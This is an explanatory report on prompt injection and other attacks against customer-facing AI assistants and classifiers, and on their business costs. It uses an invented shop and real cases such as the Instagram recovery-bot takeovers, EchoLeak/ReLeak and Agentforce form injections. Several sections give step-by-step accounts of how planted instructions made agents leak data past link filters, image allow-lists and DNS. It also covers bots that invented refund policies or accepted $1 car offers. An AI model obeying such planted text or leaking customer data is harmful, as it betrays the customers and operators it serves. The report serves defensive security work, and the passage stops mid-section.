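# Adversarial manipulation of AI components in customer-facing products, and what it costs the business

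## AI components in products and what it means to corrupt one

An AI component is the part of a product whose output comes from a trained model, together with its instructions, data sources and tools. A trained model is software that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples of AI components include a bank's chat assistant, the program that decides whether a card payment looks fraudulent, and the program that picks which hotels appear at the top of a travel site. The company that puts the component in front of customers is its operator. Operators commonly build on a model that someone else trained, and any company that provides them with the model, the chat software, data or code is a supplier.

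Standards bodies use the broader term "AI system". ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines one as an engineered system that generates "outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. In customer-facing products those outputs mostly come from three kinds of component:

- An assistant talks with customers and often acts for them. It runs on a large language model, which produces text in response to text. Before the customer's first word, the model receives the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. Many assistants also hold permissions, which are actions they can carry out, such as issuing a refund or changing an email address.
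- A classifier screens. It puts each input into a category: fraud or genuine, malware or harmless, the account holder's face or a stranger's.
- A ranking or recommendation system decides what a customer sees first.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes generative AI, which includes assistants, from predictive AI, which includes classifiers. According to the taxonomy, predictive systems still made up most industrial uses of AI in March 2025. An operator who worries only about the chatbot may therefore be overlooking most of the models in the business.

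### An invented shop

An online shop that runs all three kinds of component will serve as a numerical example. The shop and all its figures are invented.

| Invented shop | Figure |
|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000,000 |
| Margin per customer | $40 a year |
| Support conversations | 500,000 a month |
| Cost of a conversation with the assistant | $0.50 |
| Cost of a conversation with a person | $5 |
| Saving from the assistant | $2.25 million a month |
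| Largest refund the assistant can issue | $200 |
| Share of conversations that are attacks | 1 in 10,000, or 50 a month |

If the assistant handles all 500,000 conversations a month, it saves the shop $4.50 on each, or $27 million a year, compared with $40 million of margin from the whole customer base. This gives the shop's owner a strong reason to keep the assistant running.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

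Security engineers traditionally sort harm to a computer system by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means information reaches only the people entitled to it. Availability means the service works when customers need it. Integrity, for an AI component, means it does what its operator intends and nobody else has steered or altered it, so corrupting a component means breaking its integrity.

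Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that serves the attacker's objective. A shop assistant manipulated into handing out refunds meets both conditions, unlike one that only answers in gibberish. Their availability category covers attempts to keep other people from using the system, including queries designed to use up computing time. Their privacy category covers leaks of customer data and of the model itself. For generative systems they add a fourth category, misuse, in which someone gets round the restrictions that the owner placed on the system.

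One incident can easily fall under several of these headings, and a loss of integrity often comes first. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* describes a demonstration at the 2025 DEF CON hacking conference. Researchers from the security company Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent belonging to the consultancy McKinsey and connected it to a test copy of a customer-records system. They then steered the agent (a loss of integrity) into giving up the records (a loss of confidentiality). No real customer's data was at stake, and the demonstration is evidence that this kind of attack can work, not of how often it happens.

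The Instagram account takeovers of spring 2026 affected all three properties. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), strangers got an AI-assisted recovery system to send them password-reset links for other people's accounts, private messages became accessible to them, and Meta then disabled the tool that locked-out users relied on. The loss of availability therefore resulted from Meta's own repair.

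### Attacks and ordinary errors

AI components also go wrong without an attacker. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but the airline's bereavement travel page ruled out claims after the trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

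PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the case as the point where companies' legal exposure for invented policies became clear. It uses the word "confabulation" for this kind of error: the system has no answer and fills the gap with something that sounds like one. (Whether that is what happened at Air Canada is uncertain, since the airline never told the tribunal what sort of chatbot it had.)

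Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy covers only deliberate interference, so it leaves out such flaws. The difference between a flaw and deliberate interference may not matter to a customer who has been shown a worthless promise, but it matters to the operator in two ways.

Moffatt won the legal case partly because it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. A person who had talked the chatbot into inventing a discount would struggle to make the same argument, but another customer whom an attacker had misled through the chatbot might make it quite well.

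The other is statistical. An operator can estimate how often ordinary errors occur by reading a random sample of conversations, but such a sample can easily miss attacks. In the invented shop, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no attacks. A component that is accurate on average can still be easy to exploit, because an attacker searches for the rare input that works and can then reuse it.

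### Where an attacker can reach

An attacker can get at an AI component in five places.

1. What users type or submit. This means messages to the assistant, photographs for a face check, or the details of an order that a fraud classifier will judge. Direct prompt injection happens here: the attacker types text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions. Evasion happens here too, when someone changes an input so that a classifier gives the wrong answer while the classifier itself stays the same. Vassilev and colleagues regard attacks without inside knowledge as the most practical, because they need only the interface that every user has.

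2. Content the component reads. Reviews, emails, web pages and payment references all end up in front of a model, and strangers wrote many of them. When the attacker's text arrives this way the prompt injection is indirect, and the victim is usually some other customer who asked an innocent question. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test on a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They put text in the description field of a €0.02 transfer. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, that text could turn the answer into a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. They work for Blue41, a company that sells protection against such attacks, and this was a test, not a theft. Still, the price of entry was two cents.

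3. The data and the model behind it. Poisoning means planting material in the data that a model learns from, retrieves or remembers, so that its later output changes. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Usage varies here: ETSI keeps "data poisoning" for training data, while Microsoft's security researchers also apply "poisoning" to the notes an assistant stores about its user.

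4. Its instructions and code. Whoever can edit the shop's system prompt changes every conversation at once, without having to trick the model. The same goes for the software around the model, much of which comes from suppliers or from public code libraries.

5. The tools and accounts it is connected to. The shop's assistant can look up orders and issue refunds. An attacker who steers the assistant borrows those abilities, as in the Zenity demonstration. An attacker who breaks into the order database can work in the opposite direction and feed the assistant false records, which it will then act on in good faith, so to speak.

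NIST's taxonomy makes a similar division, but by the attacker's capabilities. Query access corresponds roughly to the first place on the list, control of resources to the second, control of training data or of the model to the third, and control of source code to the fourth. No capability corresponds to connected tools, which appear only as something an attack can compromise. That is reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks on models, but it gives a little too little detail for someone who runs a product, because most of the financial risk is in the tools.

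An attack can involve more than one of these places. A sentence hidden in a product review (content) might lead the assistant to issue a refund (tools) to someone who never spoke to it.

### What attackers want

Money is the obvious motive: a refund, a discount, or an order that the fraud classifier should have stopped.

Attackers often use access to accounts to make money. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* mentions reports that hijackers sold high-profile accounts on the dark web. This kind of theft is not new. NAAG's *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call on Meta*, a 2024 statement unrelated to AI from the association of US state attorneys general, describes how scammers use stolen Facebook and Instagram accounts to take personal information, read private messages and pose as the owner to cheat the owner's contacts. A shop account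 with a saved address and card may be worth much more to a thief than the $40 a year it is worth to the shop.

Some people only want to deface the assistant. They get it to insult the company or praise something vile, then publish a screenshot. A cap on refunds doesn't deter them because they aren't seeking one.

Some attackers are competitors or sellers who want their own goods recommended. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to add a favourable note to the memory of the reader's AI assistant. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. A typical prompt was an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, in fields that included health and finance, and ready-made tools for doing this were freely available. Microsoft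 counted attempts and notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time, so the figures are evidence that ordinary firms are willing to try this, but they don't measure how many recommendations changed. The targets were general assistants, but sellers have the same incentive to manipulate a shop's assistant if it recommends products.

The last motive is free use of the model. *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* (Brejlová), a report on the Czech news site Lupa.cz, describes how outsiders can use simple customer chatbots as a substitute for paid AI services. Someone has the shop's assistant write code or essays, and the shop pays for the computing. This is a borderline case under the definitions. The user has bypassed a restriction if the shop limited the assistant to its own business, but otherwise the model is working normally for someone it wasn't meant to serve.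 *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by counting misuse of a properly functioning AI as a source of harm, alongside attacks on it.

### From attack to loss

Kato and colleagues map the links between failures in an information system and harm to individuals and society. For a business, this harm leads to financial losses in six ways.

Direct theft is the easiest loss to count and, in the invented shop, surprisingly small. If all 50 attacks in a month succeeded and each took the full $200, the shop would lose $10,000, less than half a percent of what the assistant saves. This estimate is pessimistic in assuming that every attack succeeds, but optimistic in assuming that the number of attacks stays at 50. SecurityWeek reports that some criminals in the Instagram case shared videos and instructions. If a shared method multiplied the shop's attacks by a hundred,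 the loss under the same assumptions would be $1 million a month, or 44% of the saving.

Next, the shop has to find the fault, fix it, restore accounts and tell people, as Meta did in June 2026 with its *Notice of security incident* (2026) to users. It may have to switch the assistant off in the meantime, which costs $75,000 a day in extra staff time, assuming the shop can find the staff. One day's cost is more than seven times the theft in the worst month at the starting rate.

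Some customers leave, and each one costs the business $40 of margin a year. Losing 250 customers therefore costs as much over a year as that worst month of theft. Even customers the attack never affected may leave after reading about it.

Lost sales are harder to see. Existing customers buy less, or newcomers go elsewhere. A corrupted ranking can reduce sales without anyone complaining, because a customer who sees a worse product first doesn't know which product should have been there.

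Legal costs can start very low. Of the C$812.02 in the Air Canada case, C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and tribunal fees. That figure excludes what the airline spent arguing the case. The danger for an operator is that an assistant can repeat the same false promise to thousands of people.

Finally, the product gets more expensive to run. The shop might add a second model to check each message, or send more refunds to a person for approval. If the checks cost five cents a conversation, the shop pays $25,000 a month, two and a half times the most that 50 attackers could steal. It pays this even in months when nobody attacks.

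## Deciding what the component is allowed to do

An attacker who manipulates an AI component can use its permissions, so the operator's first task is to decide what the component may do. An assistant that can only answer questions from a help page might mislead a customer or embarrass the company, but it can't give away an account. Most of the work of setting these limits requires no knowledge of machine learning.

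### The permission list

The operator makes a table with one row for each permission and fills it in like this:

1. List everything the component can do. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf*, advises businesses to list a chatbot's actions separately from what it can say. Small actions count, such as emailing a customer a copy of the chat. The place to look is the software that connects the component to other systems. The system prompt is a poor guide, because it may forbid the assistant to change an email address while the software still allows it.
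2. Write down who can trigger each action. The honest answer may be wider than the intended one. For the shop's refunds, it may include anyone who can post a product review.
3. Write down what proof of identity that person must give. "None" is fine for checking whether a product is in stock.
4. Write down whether ordinary code or the model enforces the check. Ordinary code can compare the email address someone gives with the address on file, and no amount of charm or urgency changes the result. A model with instructions to make the same comparison receives the rule and the attacker's words together, as text, and the attacker's words may win.

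For the invented shop, a first draft might look like this:

| Permission (invented shop) | Who can trigger it | Proof of identity | What enforces the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | The customer who placed it | Login | Code |
| Refund up to $200 | The customer who placed the order | Login, plus a good reason | Code checks the login, the model judges the reason |
| Change an account's email address | The account holder | Answers to questions in the chat | The model |
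| Email a transcript of the chat | Anyone | None | Nothing |

Order look-ups are well protected. Any logged-in customer with a convincing story can get a refund. Email changes are the most dangerous, because whoever controls the address can usually reset the password and take over the account.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The term dates from the 1980s. In the original story, a compiler (a program that turns a programmer's code into working software) had permission to write to the file where a computing company kept its billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user didn't have to break into anything, because the system checked the compiler's authority instead of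 the user's.

Assistants are prone to the same mistake. An assistant may use a single software account with wide permissions to serve every customer, and what a customer types may be the only indication of who they are. The usual fix is to have code attach the logged-in customer's identity to each action, so the assistant can do for a customer only what the customer could do alone. This is hard to apply to people who can't log in, such as those Instagram built its recovery tool to help.

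### The Instagram takeovers

Meta launched its AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026 and listed password resets among the actions it could take or soon would (Meta, 2026). Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada.

Attackers abused a tool called High Touch Support. According to Meta's notice to Nebraska's attorney general, people locked out of Instagram could use it to request a password-reset link by email. An attacker named someone else's account and supplied an email address that had never belonged to it. The system should have refused any address that didn't match the one on file, but a bug kept it from checking this properly. It sent the link to the attacker, who could then set a new password.

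Krebs on Security (2026) described the attack based on a video that attackers had posted on Telegram. The person in the video connected from what appeared to be the target's home area, opened a chat with the support assistant and asked it to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent that address a one-time code that allowed a password reset. (Meta's notice mentions a link instead of a code.) The hijacked accounts included the dormant Obama White House account and those of the retailer Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force. Attackers defaced some of these accounts with pro-Iranian messages.

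Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to the owner's phone, seems to have stopped the attack. Meta said a new password let the attacker in only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, and Krebs on Security reported that the attackers said the same. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote instead that the new email address let hackers complete two-factor authentication. That probably refers to the emailed code, which doesn't prove who owns the account when the attacker chooses the address. I would trust the version that Meta and the attackers agree on.

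Meta told users that the misuse ran from 17 April to 31 May, so it went on for about six weeks before the company noticed. It may have started earlier, since Tangermann cites Telegram messages, reviewed by the news site 404 Media, according to which the weakness had existed for several months.

### How many accounts

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted accounts without two-factor authentication whose passwords had been reset through the tool and that an attacker had probably logged into. The total is an upper bound, since the real owners may have made some of those resets to get back into their own accounts.

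It isn't certain whether the 20,225 people affected were all American. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) says they were, but Maine's form requires only the total number of persons affected, and Meta's letter to Nebraska gives no national figure. Meta reported 30 people in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which together have about 1% of the US population. If all the victims were American and spread evenly across the population, those states would have had about 200 of them instead of 67. Attackers may have preferred targets in bigger states, but a total that includes other countries seems a simpler explanation for the gap.

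Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, cited internal Meta documents for a larger figure of roughly 34,000 affected accounts. Attackers breached 20,000 of these, and in more than 3,500 cases they also took over and changed the username. Short usernames are worth money, and the attackers claimed to have seized some with a resale value of over half a million dollars. The remaining accounts, about 14,000, were affected in some way but not breached. Isaac and Tan don't explain what happened to those, though two-factor authentication may have protected many of them.

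### Was it the chatbot or the code?

Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and the bug was in "a separate code path". Its spokesperson Andy Stone told Isaac and Tan that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

Most outsiders described it differently. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* describes attackers talking the chatbot into handing over accounts, and cites experts who class this as prompt injection. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, likewise describes hackers repeatedly tricking the chatbot. But in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection. He thought the mistake was connecting a support bot to something that could give away an account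 in one step.

The published evidence favours Willison over the "persuaded chatbot" version. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which the attacker makes a short, polite request, with no elaborate story and no attempt to override the assistant's instructions. This fits Meta's explanation that the model passed the address along and other software failed to check it. It would also fit a model that was supposed to check the address and did it badly. Outsiders can't see which program was responsible for the check. Meta can, but it has an obvious incentive to describe the failure as a bug.

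The repair depends on who is right. If Meta is right, the permission list would have looked fine, because it required proof of control of the address on file and relied on code to enforce that, but the code was wrong. The repair is then to correct the comparison, add a test that requests a reset with the wrong address and confirms that no link goes out, and inspect every other route into the same code, whether or not it involves AI. A model that was harder to fool wouldn't have helped. Consistent with this account, Meta promised to fix the check and review similar recovery processes across its platforms.

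If the model itself was doing the check, correcting one comparison would leave it in charge of other decisions. Better instructions would make the model harder to fool but not make it safe. Meta would have to go through each of the model's permissions and move the decision into code.

Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that "the model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls", which is a fair description in either case. An operator who can't tell which kind of fault it has should put the check in code directly before the action, so that every request has to pass it, and then test that code with false requests.

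### What happened afterwards

Meta switched off the tool on 31 May. It also cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before they could get back in. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports that attacks continued after Meta had announced a fix. Meta wrote to state attorneys general on 5 June. Its notice to users is dated 12 June, but Maine's listing says users were notified on 19 June. The listing also says Meta offered them no identity-theft protection.

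Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that she got her account back in five to ten minutes. Other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

Reuters reported that Meta's shares fell by more than 5% in one day, but the hack may explain only part of the fall because investors were already worried about the company's spending on AI.

It is unclear whether Meta ever relaunched the tool. Meta promised the attorneys general that it would fix the check before any relaunch, and a week later it told users that it had fixed the bug but didn't mention a relaunch. The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw list one paused experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and record a decision to leave everything else on.

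No lawsuit or official inquiry over these takeovers seems to have become public. Meta had previously faced legal and official pressure for giving hacked users too little help. The complaint in *Isgur v. Meta* (2024), a class action, accuses the company of doing nothing for people who lose their accounts to hackers, and blames layoffs in its support team. It also cites a letter, announced by NAAG, in which 41 state attorneys general said complaints about account takeovers had risen by 270% to 740% in a year and called on Meta to review how it protected accounts. Although these are accusations rather than findings, they help explain why Meta wanted an assistant that could do more than give advice.

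Meta has continued to automate support. In June it introduced an agent that other businesses can use to book appointments and complete transactions with their customers. In August it announced a wider release of an assistant for software developers, which would reach all of them by mid-September (Meta, 2026). The announcement's examples are questions about paperwork and access rights, where a wrong answer does less damage than wrongly resetting a password.

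### The transcript that became a phishing email

Unlike a password reset, emailing someone a copy of a chat doesn't appear to need a check, so many operators would leave that row of the table blank.

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes tests that Inti De Ceukelaire presented at the 2026 DEF CON conference. Over a few weekends, the tests earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting security flaws. De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that arranges such rewards.

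A transcript contains whatever the visitor typed, so a visitor who can also choose its recipient can use the company's mail system to send any message to anyone. In one case the chatbot also accepted messages by email and trusted the sender's address, which is easy to forge. De Ceukelaire posed as a customer and got the chatbot to send that customer a phishing message from the company's own support address. This is another confused deputy, because the chatbot used its authority to send mail in the company's name for someone who had no such authority.

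Ayoub and De Ceukelaire note that most security teams would treat the transcript problem on its own as something to know about, not something to fix urgently. It became serious in combination with a weak identity check. Heaton adds that a chatbot with no prompt-injection problem at all can still be misused in this way. (The write-up is a collection of successes, so it doesn't show how common the flaw is.)

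Two other results from the same work affect how an operator should fill in the proof column. In one test, De Ceukelaire logged in honestly and still received another customer's data, because two programs read the same typed email address differently. Code should therefore take the customer's identity from the login and never from text in the chat. The second result was that where a chatbot limited guesses at a security code, an attacker could try the company's automated phone system instead, and in one case the researchers took over an account by guessing four digits of a social security number. If several channels lead to the same permission, an attacker needs only the proof that the weakest one requires.

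### Four ways to handle a risky permission

The operator can remove the permission, cap it, require proof that code checks, or require a person's approval.

Removing a capability works even if an attacker completely controls the model. But customers then need another way to do the task, and a locked-out user may not have one. It is hard to say how much they would lose. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in the US and Canada. This is a relative increase, so if 50 owners in 100 had succeeded before, about 65 would now. Meta doesn't give the starting rate, and it credits several changes, including better recognition of familiar devices, so the figure doesn't show how much letting an assistant send reset links helped.

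The operator can often remove one part of a capability and keep the rest. A chatbot that sends transcripts only to the address on file is still useful to almost everyone, and a visitor without an account can copy the text from the screen.

A cap limits the loss from each successful attack. The invented shop's $200 limit applies to each refund, so 5,000 fraudulent refunds could still add up to a large loss. The shop therefore also needs a limit per customer and a limit on the day's total. These limits inconvenience customers with large claims and, if attackers use up the daily total, everyone else who wants a refund that day. Caps don't suit all-or-nothing permissions, such as giving someone access to an account. The nearest equivalent is a delay, where the shop holds a change of email address for a day and sends a warning to the old address. Honest customers then have to wait a day, and the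 warning doesn't help if a thief already controls the old inbox.

When code checks proof of identity, most customers need only perhaps a minute to fetch a passcode from their phone. The check is much harder for people who have lost access to both their phone and their email. They need an alternative, and attackers will look for it too. Meta had added an optional selfie video as another way to prove identity, but a face check is itself a classifier that someone can try to fool.

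A human reviewer can handle cases that no rule anticipated, but customers have to wait, and people can be manipulated too. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers have long talked human support staff into giving them access. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also show how an attacker can mislead the reviewer. An email can display one message to a person and contain another for the model, and forged quotations can look like a colleague's earlier approval, in one example for a $4,200 refund. The reviewer therefore needs to see the order and account records directly, not just the assistant's summary.

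For the invented shop, the choices might come out like this:

| Permission (invented shop) | Choice | Who is inconvenienced |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Keep, with code checking the login | Customers who have forgotten their password |
| Refund up to $200 | Keep the cap, add limits per customer and per day, pay only to the original card | Customers with large claims or a cancelled card |
| Change an account's email address | Require a code from the current address or phone, otherwise a person | Customers who have lost both |
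| Email a transcript of the chat | Send only to the address on file | Visitors without an account |

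## Finding how text can steer an assistant

A permission list limits what a manipulated assistant can do. To find out who could manipulate it and through which texts, the operator needs to know how a language model handles its input.

A language model takes in one long stretch of text and continues it. In the invented shop, that text begins with the system prompt, followed by the customer's messages, and may include a product review or an order note that the software fetched. The model splits all of it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Chat software puts labels between the parts, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the labels are also tokens, and the model only learns the weighting from examples, so nothing reliably stops a sentence in a review from affecting the output as a sentence in the system prompt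 would.

### Why the database repair doesn't carry over

Web developers dealt with a similar-looking problem years ago with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose the shop's search box pastes the customer's words between quotation marks in an SQL command. A visitor can type a closing quotation mark and then a command of their own, and the database will carry it out. This is called SQL injection, and it has let attackers read or change entire databases through ordinary web forms.

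The fix is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the customer's text separately as the value for that slot. The database then treats the text only as something to search for, even if it contains a command.

David C (2025) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model has no such slot. A database handles instructions and data differently, but for a model "there is only ever 'next token'". David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The flaw in an ordinary confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file, can be corrected.

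Models keep getting better at ignoring planted instructions. David C accepts that training helps, and so does marking which text is data. How much these measures help with current models needs testing before release. But a lower failure rate doesn't guarantee that attacks will fail. If a model gives way once in 1,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 3,000 has about a 95% chance of getting through. Google's security staff seem to agree. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that this isn't a problem one solves and moves on from.

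The practical advice is to assume that some injections will succeed. At worst, a successful injection lets the attacker do anything that direct access to the assistant's tools would allow. If the business can't accept that risk, David C suggests a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

### When the customer types the instructions

The best-known direct injections are pranks. In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told a ChatGPT-based sales chatbot at a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to call each answer a binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. His screenshot of the exchange became popular, but he did not get the car.

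A month later, Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery company DPD in Britain, asked its chatbot about a missing parcel. The chatbot couldn't help or connect him to a person, so he amused himself by getting it to swear and write a poem about how useless DPD was. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat. Beauchamp had a real complaint and was hardly an attacker in the usual sense. A working route to a person would probably have prevented the incident.

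Neither chatbot could do anything except talk, so the damage was limited to embarrassment, but later assistants have tools. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test in which the security company's researchers attacked a travel-booking agent made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without programming. With simple typed instructions, they got the agent to reveal payment card data and book a trip for $0. No real traveller was involved, but a real travel firm might grant an agent similar permissions. As in the permission list, the fix is to have code take the customer's identity from the login and set the price.

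An operator can look for direct injection by going through the permission list and asking, for each action, what happens if the customer tells the assistant to do it.

### When the product runs what the model wrote

Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, had a different weakness, in the software that displayed its answers. Browsers treat certain sequences of characters in a web page as code. If a page displays a model's answer without neutralising those sequences, anyone who steers the model can add code to the page.

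Researchers at the news site Cybernews demonstrated this in 2025:

1. They sent Lena a message that began as a product question and went on to request an answer in web-page format, including an image that didn't exist.
2. The browser tried to load the image, failed, and ran the backup instructions that came with it.
3. Those instructions sent the researchers the browser's session cookie, a small file that proves a user has logged in.
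4. When the researchers asked for a human, the saved conversation opened in a support agent's browser and the same thing happened there.

The agent's cookie was the more valuable because a thief might have used it to enter the support system as a member of staff. Cybernews told Lenovo, which fixed the flaw before the researchers published their findings. No criminal use is known.

An old technique repairs this fault completely. The product converts special characters so that the browser displays them instead of acting on them. This removes some formatting, but the operator can restore most of it by allowing a short list of harmless elements, such as bold type. The same caution applies wherever a model's output goes into another program, including a database or a spreadsheet.

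### When the instructions arrive by email

With indirect injection the attacker never talks to the assistant. EchoLeak, which Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025, is the case that most later work refers to. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account, and a case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), goes through the safeguards that the attack got past:

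1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions in it, worded innocently enough to pass Microsoft's classifier for injected text.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot retrieved the email as background, so the attacker's sentences joined the text that the model was working from.
3. The instructions had Copilot find confidential information and attach it to the end of a web address. Microsoft's software removed outside links in the usual notation but missed a less common one that puts the address on a separate line.
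4. A link needs a click, so the attack used an image. Browsers load images automatically, and the request for this one would carry the confidential text to the attacker.
5. The page had a list of sites from which the browser could load images. The attack went through a Microsoft Teams address that was on the list.

Researchers demonstrated this exploit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. The researchers call it a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email.

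Microsoft closed those routes, and on 3 December 2026 the same research team published three more in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), written for Cato Networks, which had bought the team's company. All three begin with an unread email, as EchoLeak did, but they differ in how the data gets out.

One attack used an image again. Tamilselvan (2026) explains in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* that the browser's list covered the image, but not the request that a trusted Microsoft service then made to the outside address. Another attack had Copilot save a document with a link containing confidential data. Between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, Microsoft's background software contacted the address, apparently to inspect the link. The last attack used Copilot's ability to run code. Microsoft describes the machines that run this code as cut off from the network,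 but the researchers' code sent data out directly because the restriction depended on settings that the code could change.

Cato knows of no affected customers. It reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September, the document flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. The image flaw stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it. Faisal also notes that each ability Copilot had gained (displaying images, writing files, running code) had become a new way for data to leave.

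### When the instructions arrive through a form

Copilot mostly serves a company's own staff. Contact forms are closer to the customer-facing case, because their purpose is to let strangers write to the business. Agentforce, a platform for AI agents from the customer-records company Salesforce, can read what people submit through such forms. So can agents built in Copilot Studio. Researchers have attacked this route at least four times, and found a way through each time:

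| Made public | Attack and product | How the data got out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ForcedLeak, Agentforce | An image from an expired web domain | Salesforce recovered the domain and limited links to approved addresses |
| April 2026 | ShareLeak, Copilot Studio | Email | Microsoft had issued a patch in January |
| April 2026 | PipeLeak, Agentforce | Email | Salesforce made human confirmation the default for email actions |
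| September 2026 | SalesBleed, Agentforce | The look-up of a web address | Salesforce had repaired its link filter in August |

The attacker submits the form with instructions in a field such as "comments". When the agent later processes the enquiry, either at an employee's request or as routine work, it carries out those instructions with its own permissions. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that in Capsule Security's ShareLeak demonstration, the agent could access customers' names, addresses and phone numbers and email them to an outsider. In PipeLeak, a single form submission was enough to extract customer records in bulk.

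ForcedLeak had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Salesforce had already restricted where images could come from, but Willison explains that its list of allowed domains still included one the company had let expire. The researchers registered that domain and saw the data arrive in their server's logs.

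Salesforce responded with Trusted URLs, a feature that removes links to unapproved addresses, but Zenity's SalesBleed attack got past it. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, says the data left through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. Before a browser contacts a site, it looks up the site's name, and that query can reach a directory server controlled by the name's owner. Data hidden in the name can therefore leak even if the page never loads. Zenity's test took company names and the sizes of sales deals, but the instructions could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach.

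It isn't clear how well Microsoft's January patch worked. CSO Online reports that Microsoft patched ShareLeak and that users don't need to do anything. Claw Times, summarising coverage elsewhere, says the patch didn't fully prevent data from leaving. Both reports may be based on Capsule's finding that data got out even when Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the behaviour. That finding could describe the product before the patch, after it, or both.

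All four were demonstrations by researchers. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes Capsule's discoveries and the two companies' patches, although its title suggests an actual theft.

### When the instructions stay in memory

Many assistants save facts about their users and add them to later conversations. If an attacker plants a sentence in that memory, the assistant keeps adding it to the model's input long after the attack.

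The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft studied work this way. Each button links to an assistant's website, with a prompt already written into the address. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the page and the instruction to favour the company in future conversations. When the reader clicks, the assistant receives the whole prompt as if the reader had typed it.

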